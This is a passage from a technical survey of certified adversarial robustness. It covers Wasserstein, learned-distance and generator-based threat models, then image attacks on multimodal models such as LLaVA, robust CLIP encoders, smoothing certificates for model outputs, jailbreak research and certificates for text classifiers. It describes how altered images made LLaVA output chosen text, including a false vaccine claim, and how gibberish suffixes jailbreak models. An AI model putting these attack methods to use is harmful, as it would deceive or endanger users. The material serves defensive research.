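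Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, attacked the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had trained to be robust. At one radius, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 82% under the original attack and 20% under the new one. They also found a flaw in the definition of Wasserstein distance between images. It rescales each image, which discards total brightness, so a uniformly darkened copy is at distance zero from the original. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the robustly trained digit classifier misclassify 86% of the test images. They fixed the definition by requiring total brightness to stay the same.

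A proof of robustness would end this exchange of attacks and repairs, but bound propagation does not easily provide one. If a digit is drawn with 100 white pixels, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01 allows any one of them to turn black by moving its brightness to a neighboring pixel. Only one can do so at a time, but interval bounds record each pixel's range separately, so they allow all 100 to turn black at once. The resulting box contains an image with no digit, which no useful classifier would label the same way as the original. Wong and colleagues identified this as a basic obstacle to certifying Wasserstein robustness with existing methods.

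Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoided the obstacle with randomized smoothing. They described the difference between two images as a list of flows, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels, giving how much brightness passes between them. If distance is counted along rows and columns, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other. A total of absolute values is an ℓ1 norm, so an existing smoothing theorem for ℓ1 applies once the noise goes into the flows instead of the pixels. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a share p of the votes. After a correction for straight-line distance between pixels, the certified radius is

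$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{4} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, this gives about 0.0115.

Noise in the flows also distorts the image less than noise in the pixels. Within a patch of k by k pixels, flow noise only moves brightness around, so the patch's total brightness changes only through flows across its edge. The variance of that total grows with 4k, compared with k² with independent pixel noise. On handwritten digits, the best median certified radius (the radius at which half the test images are both correctly classified and certified) was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise.

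A radius of 0.0132 allows 1.3% of a digit's ink to move by one pixel. Shifting the whole digit sideways by one pixel requires a radius of 1, about 76 times as large, so the certificate does not cover even the smallest shift. On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.000223, enough to move about one part in 4,500 of the image's brightness by one pixel.

Levine and Feizi report that their digit classifier withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than the certified radius. They used the attack by Wong and colleagues, which later work showed to be weak, so the true gap is probably smaller. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports that the same defence, applied to time series, brought only limited gains in accuracy and in the share of inputs certified.

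The set this certificate covers has an exact definition with no learned parts, and the only uncertainty in the proof comes from sampling. It is less clear that the set is the right one. The distance that defines it treats shifts as small changes, but training with that distance has not yet produced models that handle shifts better. Hu and colleagues trained models against their stronger attack and tested them on ordinary image changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 69.5% on mildly blurred images. It fell from 94.5% to 84.0% on images shifted by a tenth of their width, mostly because the robust model was also less accurate on unmodified images. On digits, the robust model did worse than an ordinary one on every rotation and blur they tried.

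### Distances that a network has learned

Transport cost still knows nothing about what a picture shows. Learned distances try to capture this by comparing images inside a neural network. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It runs each image through an image classifier, collects the values that every layer computes, rescales them and joins them into one long vector φ(x). The distance is the ordinary ℓ2 distance between two such vectors:

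$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed a threat model that includes all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. To check it against human vision, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated closely with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94). Because this correlation uses averages over whole classes of attack, it is weaker evidence about any single pair of images.

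They then trained classifiers on the worst images they could find inside the LPIPS ball, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. They tested the classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack not used in training: ℓ2 changes, ℓ∞ changes, warping, recolouring, and changes to the JPEG encoding. An image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five attacks.

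| Training | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| Against ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% |

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by noting that attacks people find equally visible can lie at very different ℓp distances from the original but at similar LPIPS distances, so a single LPIPS radius covers them all. This is good evidence that a more human-like distance gives broader robustness. But the result is not certified, and the researchers' strongest attack inside the LPIPS ball cut the perceptually trained model's accuracy to 2.4%.

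A certificate for a learned distance can be easy to obtain. If a classifier computes its scores from φ(x) alone, and this last step has a known Lipschitz constant, the margin formula for Lipschitz certificates applies with φ(x) in place of x. It proves that every image within a certain LPIPS distance of x gets the same answer. But this helps only if images that look the same have nearly the same φ(x), and they may not, because φ is computed by an ordinary network, and ordinary networks have adversarial examples.

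Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked DreamSim, the leading learned distance at the time, which combines features from three large vision models and was trained further on human judgements. Each test item has a reference image and two variations, and the variation that people find more similar to the reference should get the smaller distance. DreamSim's distances matched people's choices 96.2% of the time. When the reference image was changed by a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5, which left it looking the same, agreement fell to 46.3%. At size 2 it was 0.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

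A ball in DreamSim distance would therefore leave out images that people cannot tell apart from the original. A learned distance can also put two images close together that people see as different. A certificate would then guarantee the same answer for both, which would be wrong for one of them, as with the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

Mangal and colleagues reject all certificates that rely on a learned distance as unsound, which is slightly too strong. The proof is still true of the set that the learned distance defines, but it does not cover human perception. Extending it to perception would require proving that the distance agrees with perception, which requires an exact definition of perception. The learned distance was supposed to provide that definition. Checking it against another learned distance only raises the same question about the second one.

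Ghazanfari and colleagues respond by making the distance itself provably stable. They trained a network f with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim's features, then trained it further on human judgements. The network scales its outputs to length 1, and the LipSim distance between x and y is 1 − f(x)·f(y). If x changes by δ, the distance changes by

$$|(f(x+\delta) - f(x)) \cdot f(y)| \;\le\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2$$

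The first step holds because f(y) has length 1, and the second because f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An attacker who changes an image by 0.1 in ℓ2 distance can therefore change its LipSim distance to any other image by at most 0.1.

The version with the best certificates agreed with people on 82.9% of the test items, so stability lowered agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with DreamSim. It was both correct and certified on 66.4% of items at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), on 44.9% at twice that radius and on 23.5% at three times. Attacks did much less damage than these figures allow. Another version scored 85.6% on untouched images and 72.2% under the size-2 attack that defeated DreamSim.

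LipSim's certificate is defined over an ℓ2 ball of pixels, so it does not rely on another learned metric that would itself need certifying. It rules out DreamSim's failure for small enough changes. It does not prove that LipSim assigns a small distance to a rotated or relit copy of a photograph, because such a copy is far from the original in ℓ2. The evidence that it does is still a finite collection of human judgements.

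### Sets that a generator produces

Another approach starts from examples of the changes that matter. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use pairs of images, such as the same room under two different lights. From these pairs they train a generator g, a network that takes an image x and a list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered version of x. The code determines the alteration. The threat model is every image the generator can produce from codes of limited size:

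$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Generative threat models still use a norm ball, but it contains latent codes instead of images. A small change in the code can turn fog into blur, which is a large change in pixel distance.

A researcher can obtain a certificate by treating the generator and the classifier as a single function of z and applying existing norm-ball methods. Wong and Kolter use randomized smoothing, adding noise to the code. They choose radii based on the codes that their model assigns to real alterations. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 3.9 covers half of these codes and a radius of 10.2 covers three quarters.

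This approach depends on whether the generator can reproduce real changes. Wong and Kolter test this on real altered images that the generator has not seen, searching for the code whose output is closest to each. The average error was 0.005 for twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption, and 0.006 for about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. They also prove that this error stays small if training succeeds well enough, but note that real training may never reach the theorem's ideal limit.

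The sets are useful for training even without a proof. At radius 3.9, a classifier trained on worst-case codes was 66.1% accurate under attack, compared with 37.2% for one trained directly on the corrupted images. The same kind of training raised the accuracy of a network that labels the materials in a scene from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting.

Even a small error leaves the real foggy photograph near the generated set but not in it, so a certificate for the set does not strictly apply to the photograph. Wong and Kolter suggest measuring this error as mean squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 means that a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18 brightness levels. One way to close the gap would be to also prove robustness in a norm ball around every generated image. For a CIFAR-10 image with this average error, the ball would need an ℓ2 radius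 of about 4, whereas the formally verified CIFAR-10 certificates by Tobler and colleagues had a radius of 0.141.

Ordinary smoothing relies on the cloud of noisy copies moving exactly as the image does. The flows that Levine and Feizi use meet this condition because two flows applied in turn add up. Smoothing over a generator's codes may not meet it, since running the generator on an already foggy photograph is generally different from changing the code applied to the clear one. The proof therefore applies to votes taken around codes for the original image, and an operator who receives only the foggy version doesn't have that image. Bound propagation avoids part of this problem because it can prove that the classifier itself gives the right answer on every generated image, but it also starts from the original.

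*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) certifies a classifier on the images that a generative model produces along a straight line between two codes. If the codes represent the same object facing in two directions, for example, the images along the line might show it turning. In pixel space, the line becomes a complicated curve. Most fast certifiers enclose a set in a convex shape, which has no dents or holes, so a shape around this curve also includes many images that are not on it. The paper's method, ApproxLine, approximates the non-convex set more closely and can prove properties that the usual methods cannot. However, the result covers only one path, and an object can turn in many other ways.

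A path is informative only if the images along it change in an orderly way. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra training objective that encourages this. Each training step picks two codes and a point between them, then pushes the generator to place the image from the middle point on a short route between the other two images. The objective checks only sampled points, so it doesn't prove that the images change in an orderly way everywhere.

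The most ambitious use of a generator is to verify a controller that steers an aircraft on a runway using camera images. The goal is to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. This is easy to state in terms of the aircraft's position, but nobody knows how to state it in terms of pixels. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a generator to turn the aircraft's state and a few latent numbers into an image that its camera might record, then joins the generator to the controller. The combined network takes a short list of numbers and returns a steering command, so verifiers built for small inputs can handle it, as they could the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. The paper proves that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

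This specification is much closer than a constant label to what people mean by safety. The correct steering command changes as the aircraft drifts, and the proof accounts for the consequences of each command over time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes replacing the camera with a generator as the state of the art for such systems. It adds that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of real images a controller might encounter.

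The runway proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If every training photograph shows a clear runway in daylight, the proof probably doesn't cover snow or a truck parked in the way. The researchers proposed a recall score to measure how well a generator covers real images, and used it to show that one generator was better than another. Such a score can reveal that a generator misses common conditions, but it can't show that nothing is missing, because the rarest conditions, which matter most in an accident, are the least likely to appear in the sample.

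### Realism against provability

| Set of allowed changes | How researchers certify it | What must hold for the proof to apply to real images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓp ball | Bound propagation, smoothing or Lipschitz bounds | Real changes are small in pixel values |
| Wasserstein ball | Smoothing with noise in the flows | Real changes move little brightness over short distances |
| Ball in a learned distance | A Lipschitz bound on the distance itself, for small ℓ2 changes | The distance agrees with human perception |
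| Images from a generator | Smoothing or bounding over latent codes | The generator reproduces every change that occurs |

Each replacement still relies on a norm: ℓ1 for flows, ℓ2 on pixels for LipSim, and usually ℓ2 for latent codes. As Mangal and colleagues argue, the mathematics transfers well. Anyone can calculate whether an altered photograph lies inside an ℓp or Wasserstein ball. When a learned distance or a generator defines the set, it is harder to know whether the set matches real changes, because people can test this only on samples. A claim such as "this classifier will not fail in fog" is then no more certain than those tests, however rigorous the proof about the set.

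How much this matters depends on whether the changes arise in ordinary use or come from an attacker. Changes in lighting, fog or camera position arise regardless of a generator's gaps, so tests on representative photographs give a fair estimate of how often those gaps will cause trouble. A generator-based certificate can add real assurance against such changes, provided that conditions in use resemble those in the tests. An attacker, however, searches for the gaps, and the attacks on DreamSim found them with only tiny changes. An attacker who can submit any image also has no reason to choose one that the generator could have produced.

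## Image inputs to multimodal models and the lessons of a decade of attacks and defences

Many frontier models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can change each pixel value slightly, as with an image classifier. Changes to text can't be this small, because an attacker has to replace one character or word with another. Research on norm balls therefore applies most directly to frontier models' image inputs.

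### How an image reaches the language model

In many multimodal models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors and a language model reads them. Open models usually use the image encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Training pushes the vectors for an image and its caption to point in the same direction. Researchers measure how closely two vectors align with cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

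LLaVA, an open model that much of this research attacks, uses only the image half of CLIP. The encoder cuts a 336 by 336 image into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. A small projection layer converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an image x and a prompt p, the probability of an answer y₁, …, y_T is

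$$P(y \mid x, p) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, p)$$

The image affects every factor in this product. An attacker who has the model's weights can choose a target text and calculate how to change each pixel value to make that text more likely. Earlier attacks on classifiers worked the same way, but the target was a class instead of a sentence. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so changing the first few tokens can redirect the whole answer.

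Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, altered photographs to make LLaVA output six target texts, including a false claim about vaccines and a link to a website. They attacked 25 photographs for each text. When they changed each pixel value by at most two brightness levels (an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255), LLaVA produced the exact target text in all 150 cases.

Much of the weakness lies in the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to spoil the captions of OpenFlamingo, then gave them to LLaVA, which also uses CLIP as its encoder but has a different language model. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on the altered ones. When they replaced CLIP with a robust encoder, the same altered images had almost no effect. An attacker may therefore not need the target model's weights.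 *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks built on several open encoders have steered the captions of closed commercial models with success rates above 90%.

### Robust encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues built their robust encoder by retraining CLIP with a method they call FARE. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, training minimises the following quantity for each image x:

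$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE searches the ball around x for the image z whose vector under the new encoder is farthest from the original encoder's vector for x, then adjusts the new encoder to bring the two vectors together. Because x is also in the ball, its new vector stays close to its original one, so an existing language model can use the new encoder without retraining. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to choose the right ImageNet class name under attack, which distorted its vectors for things outside those classes. FARE needs no labels and uses about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

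With an encoder trained at ε = 4/255, none of the targeted attacks succeeded at that radius. LLaVA's caption score rose from 3.1 to 40.9 under attacks that only tried to spoil the caption, but fell from 115.5 to 102.4 on untouched images. These results are empirical. A proven upper bound on the maximum in the formula would certify the encoder, but training only estimates that maximum with a ten-step attack.

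Later tests were less favourable to FARE. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained it at LLaVA's image size and doubled the attack radius to 8/255, and targeted attacks again largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the encoder's output stay close to CLIP's original vectors, which limits how far training can change the encoder.

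Other researchers dropped that requirement and used encoders trained against attacks throughout their original training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP on nearly six billion image samples. At each step, an attack altered the images so that they appeared to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them to the right ones. ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. FARE scored 70.8% and 35.4%, and the original CLIP 76.6% and 0%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network.

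Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison using AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as the original CLIP that was also trained on attacked images and captions. They then trained the language model on attacked images as well. All attacks in this table have a radius of 8/255, and each score is an average over several datasets.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, untouched | Captions, standard attack | Captions, stronger attack | Correct answers, untouched | Correct answers, stronger attack |
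|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with language model also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Training the language model on attacked images helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, this training cut the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the model with no robustness to the stronger attack. Wang and colleagues report the same failure.

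### Certificates for features and verdicts

All of these scores come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them. Two groups have instead adapted randomized smoothing to obtain proofs about multimodal models.

Xia and colleagues smooth the encoder by averaging its vectors over many noisy copies of the image. Let f be the original encoder, scaled so that its vectors have length 1, and f̂ the smoothed one. Let S be ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the noisy copies and the vector of the original image. For any altered image x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, they prove that

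$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'), f(x)\big) \ge 2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big) - 1$$

provided that the right-hand side is positive. If c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the similarity is at least 0.75 at a radius of 0.25, but only 0.48 at a radius of 0.5.

Placing a small denoising network before a real encoder and a correcting network after it can make the encoder steadier under noise. At σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius within which CLIP's similarity provably stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.455 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.3 brightness levels. The attacks that controlled LLaVA's output in all 150 cases changed pixel values by up to two levels, so this certificate does not cover them.

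Certifying an image's vector also doesn't automatically certify the model's answer. When the answer follows directly from the vector, as in choosing the closest caption from a fixed list, Xia and colleagues derive a radius within which the choice can't change. For free text, they would also need a limit on how much the language model's output can change when its input vectors change. They have no such limit and test the written answers only with attacks. Their main certificates also cover one overall vector per image, whereas LLaVA uses 576. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes certification as suited to the perception components and lists text generation and instruction-following as unsolved.

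Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid the problem by certifying a label for the model's answer. They keep the prompt fixed, make many noisy copies of the image and have the model answer each one. A second language model then labels each answer harmful or harmless. With only two classes, the standard smoothing theorem applies. If most answers are harmless by a sufficient margin, no change to the image within the certified radius can make most of them harmful. The same approach works for a robot that chooses from a short list of commands.

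The method is practical to run. On four graphics processors, processing 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds and gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies would. However, the method certifies only the majority verdict, not any particular answer the model gives a user.

The proof also depends on the second model, which judges the answers. Seferis and colleagues show that the certificate still holds if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their argument assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. Its mistakes then bring the vote closer to an even split without changing the majority. If instead 60% of the answers are harmful, and the judge labels every harmless answer correctly but misses 40% of the harmful ones, it is wrong only 24% of the time but labels 64% of the answers harmless. With enough samples, the method would certify the wrong verdict. A judge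 that is more lenient than strict seems at least as likely as one whose errors are balanced.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers learned from work on image classifiers to distrust a defence until someone has attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. They have relearned this several times with multimodal models.

Malik and colleagues tested a defence that takes little compute: adding random noise to each image before ordinary CLIP processes it. This raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The gain held against an attacker who knew about the noise and optimised over many noisy copies, but not against one with full knowledge of the defence. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only where attackers lack that knowledge. Unlike randomized smoothing, this defence does not take a vote over noisy copies, and it has no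 proof of robustness.

They also retested prompts that warn the model that an image may have been tampered with. Earlier work had found that such prompts helped, but under a stronger attack the warnings made little difference to the ordinary model.

How thoroughly an attacker searches matters as much as what the attacker knows. Schlarmann and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 10,000 steps and found that 500-step attacks succeeded much less often. Xia and colleagues attacked their protected version of CLIP at an ℓ2 radius of 8, and 79.8% of the images kept a similarity above 0.5 under a standard attack, compared with only 5.4% under an attack that adapts its step size.

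Researchers could detect these overestimates because the norm ball fixed what the attacker was allowed to do. If two attacks have the same radius and the same access to the model, the one that does more damage has searched better, and the earlier robustness figure based on the weaker attack was too high. Without a fixed set of allowed changes, an attack might do more damage only because it had more freedom. The ball is therefore useful for comparing attacks even if no real attacker would stay inside it.

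### Whether scale brings robustness

CLIP is evidence against the hope that models will become robust as they grow, without special training. It was trained on 400 million images, yet its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was zero on ImageNet and averaged zero over 13 other datasets. Mangal and colleagues suggest that more natural data need not help, because an attacker searches for inputs that such data almost never contains. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance.

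The tests on LLaVA used open models with about 7 billion parameters, so they don't establish how robust today's much larger frontier models are. Only the developers of closed models can run the same attacks on them with full access to the weights.

Scaling up training on attacked images clearly helps, as ΔCLIP shows. Malik and colleagues conclude that captions are the critical ingredient, and that scale without them is not enough. Their evidence for the second point is weak, because their example of training without captions is a small encoder trained only on ImageNet, which also differs from the best encoders in size and data. Their results suggest that size matters less than the kind of training. Two larger encoders given a final round of training on ImageNet classes had caption scores of 32.9 and 34.4 under the stronger attack, while the smaller AdvXLCLIP-L, which skipped that round, scored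 41.6.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training on attacked images often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. The resulting robustness also varies between datasets. Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP was 88.0% accurate on photographs of cars, compared with 12.7% for FARE, but only 5.0% accurate on a set of satellite images, compared with 11.1% for FARE.

### Side benefits of robust models

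Mangal and colleagues argue that norm-ball robustness is worth pursuing partly for its side effects. They cite studies linking it to better transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task), more interpretable predictions and better performance on out-of-distribution inputs.

Multimodal models provide some direct evidence on interpretability. An attack follows the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the model's output. On ordinary models, the resulting changes usually look like noise. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust models at a radius of 16/255, fragments of the text the model was meant to output began to appear in the image. This suggests that the model relies on features people can see, although the evidence is a handful of examples at a radius where the changes are already noticeable. It also points to another weakness, since an attacker who is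 free to alter the image can write on it.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. The small ImageNet encoder that Malik and colleagues tested was robust as a classifier but worked poorly in LLaVA, which had a caption score of 77.3 on unmodified COCO images with this encoder and 121.3 with CLIP. The encoder's size and limited training data may explain much of that gap. ΔCLIP recognises sketches better than the original CLIP (68.3% against 61.0%) but does much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs (46.1% against 77.5%). ΔCLIP and CLIP learned from different data, so neither result isolates the effect of robustness.

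Robust training has not made these models hallucinate less than ordinary ones. On a test of recognising whether an object is present in a picture, LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 84.8 with the best robust model that Malik and colleagues built. Newer methods have mostly eliminated the drop in score caused by robust training.

### Whether language models have outgrown the norm ball

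Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field has moved on to harder problems before solving the easy one. They call robustness to small ℓp changes a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The norm ball made sense for classifiers but does not for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Researchers studying classifiers needed the ball to keep the right answer fixed, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the right answer and so is not an attack. A rule against harmful output applies to every input, so an attacker does not have to stay close to any original input.

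Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, each with an image. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model complied with 12 requests when the image was unaltered and 24 when it was altered by up to 16/255. With FARE, a robust encoder, the numbers were 13 and 15. FARE removed most of the attack's effect, but the model still complied with about a third of the requests when the images were unaltered, and even a perfect certificate for the image would not have prevented that.

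On solving these problems, Rando and colleagues note that an automated search can't adjust text in small, continuous steps, and that people still found stronger jailbreaks than algorithms did. Without a formal goal or a limit on the attacker, they see little hope of principled defences. Evaluation is less reliable because researchers use other language models to judge harm, and those judges make mistakes and can be attacked too. Developers also update closed models without notice, so others can't reproduce results.

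Images avoid some of these difficulties. Pixel values are continuous, so automated attacks work well, and a radius limits how much the attacker can change the image. Success is also easy to measure when the attacker wants the model to produce an exact sentence, but it is as hard to judge as in any other jailbreak when the attacker wants harmful content in general. Seferis and colleagues therefore needed a second model to judge whether their attacks had succeeded.

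Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has just moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that it is valuable to demonstrate attacks on real systems, even when "harm" has no exact definition. For scientific understanding, though, they want more problems like the norm ball, which let researchers measure progress and build on each other's results. They mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible counterpart for text. Their paper therefore also defends norm-ball research as a way to learn.

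They go further and argue that a field that can't solve carefully defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. This does not quite follow. Norm-ball robustness requires the right answer on every input in the ball, while preventing jailbreaks requires only that certain outputs never appear, which a developer can pursue with separate filters and monitoring. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and that outsiders have difficulty testing layered defences. Those are good reasons to doubt that a particular filter works, but they don't show that developers must solve norm-ball robustness before they can build a better one.

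## Certificates for text and language models

An ℓp norm compares two inputs number by number, so both must have the same length. Texts vary in length, and adding one word at the start of a sentence moves every later word to a new position. Text is also discrete, so even the smallest change adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Language models convert each token into a vector, and a researcher could draw an ℓ2 ball around those vectors, but almost none of the points in the ball correspond to any text.

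Researchers therefore usually measure the distance between two texts by counting edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Other distances count whole words or tokens. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any set of inputs that has a distance, so the same definition of a certificate applies to these distances.

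Certifying text classifiers is difficult because a small edit can reverse a text's meaning. "The food here is now good" and "The food here is not good" differ by one character and are opposite reviews. A classifier that labels both correctly must give them different labels, so neither text can have a valid certificate for even a single-character edit. A valid certificate for either text would mean that the classifier mislabels one of them.

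The theorem by Mangal and colleagues shows that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, provided that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. These two reviews are one edit apart, so ε can be at most half an edit. With photographs, researchers can satisfy the assumption by choosing a smaller radius, but with text, a radius below one edit allows no changes at all. The problem is less serious for some tasks than others, since a long article about football is still about football after a few edits, whereas a single word often decides whether a short review is favourable.

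### Bounding a classifier's sensitivity to edits

The margin certificate applies directly to text. If one edit can change the gap between the top two scores by at most L, fewer than m/L edits cannot close a gap of m. With a gap of 2.7 and L = 1, no two edits can change the answer.

Researchers have derived such a bound for convolutional text classifiers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the text, and have trained classifiers for which L is 1. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four topics, these classifiers had a certified accuracy of 38.8% at one character edit and 13.9% at two. The method runs about ten thousand times faster than earlier verifiers. It does not extend directly to today's language models, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

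### Voting on deleted and rewritten copies

Randomized smoothing does not need L. Suppose a program makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with probability 90%, and has a classifier vote on what remains of each copy. If an attacker inserts a word, the program deletes it from 90% of the copies, which are then the same as they would have been without the insertion. The insertion can therefore change at most 10% of the votes. Five inserted words are all deleted from 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies, so they can change at most 41% of the votes. If 95% of the votes on the original text went to one of two classes, that class would keep at least 54% after the five insertions.

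The drawback is that the classifier sees only a tenth of the words, which is about fifty words of a 500-word article but just one word of a ten-word review. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the deletion rate to each input and extends the smoothing proof to cover varying rates.

At any deletion rate, deletion smoothing gets its guarantee by ensuring that no small group of words can decide the vote. But in the restaurant reviews, one word should decide it, and a 90% rate would delete the word "not" from nine out of ten copies.

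Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, rewrite words instead of deleting them. Their program keeps a random s of the n words in a text and replaces the others with similar words. ChatGPT-3.5 then classifies 1,000 rewritten copies of each input, and the majority wins. If an attacker has replaced d words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

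The proof treats copies that keep none of the replaced words as unaffected, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, the probability that a copy keeps at least one. Suppose each copy keeps 3 of 10 words. If one word is replaced, Δ = 0.3, so with two classes the winner needs more than 80% of the vote to be certified. If two words are replaced, Δ = 0.53, and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

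The average certified size was 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. An older method that hides words without replacing them reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

These guarantees are weaker than they look, because the proof assumes that the replacement words depend only on the words the program kept. But the program replaces a word with one of its own synonyms, so an attacker who changes "good" to "awful" also affects the copies in which that word is replaced, since they now contain synonyms of "awful".

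The full formula also multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the worst-case chance that the answer changes when a copy keeps an attacked word. Wang and colleagues approximate γ by the winning class's share of the vote on the unattacked text. In the ten-word example, this lowers the share needed to certify one replaced word from 80% to about 71%. The approximation assumes independence, and an attacker can look for the words that violate that assumption.

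A language model first shortens each input to its most important words, and the certified size is the number of changes allowed in the shortened text. But the attacker edits the original text, and changing one word there may alter which other words the model keeps.

For the mathematics problems, a one-word certificate guarantees the same answer under every possible replacement, not just synonyms, including when "three apples" becomes "thirty apples". If the certificate holds and the model solves the original problem, it gets the altered one wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict in handwritten digits, but only at large radii, whereas here it appears at a radius of one word, the smallest possible.

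Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, add that smoothing applies largely to classification and that a smoothed model is only as accurate as the original is on altered inputs. They certify models against random typos and formatting changes instead. Such changes tend to shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction, and subtracting the average shift can recover some accuracy without retraining the whole model. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability over random changes, so it helps ordinary users but does not cover an attacker who picks the most damaging typo.

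### Checking a prompt with parts erased

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defends against jailbreaks that append a string of gibberish to a harmful request. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all.

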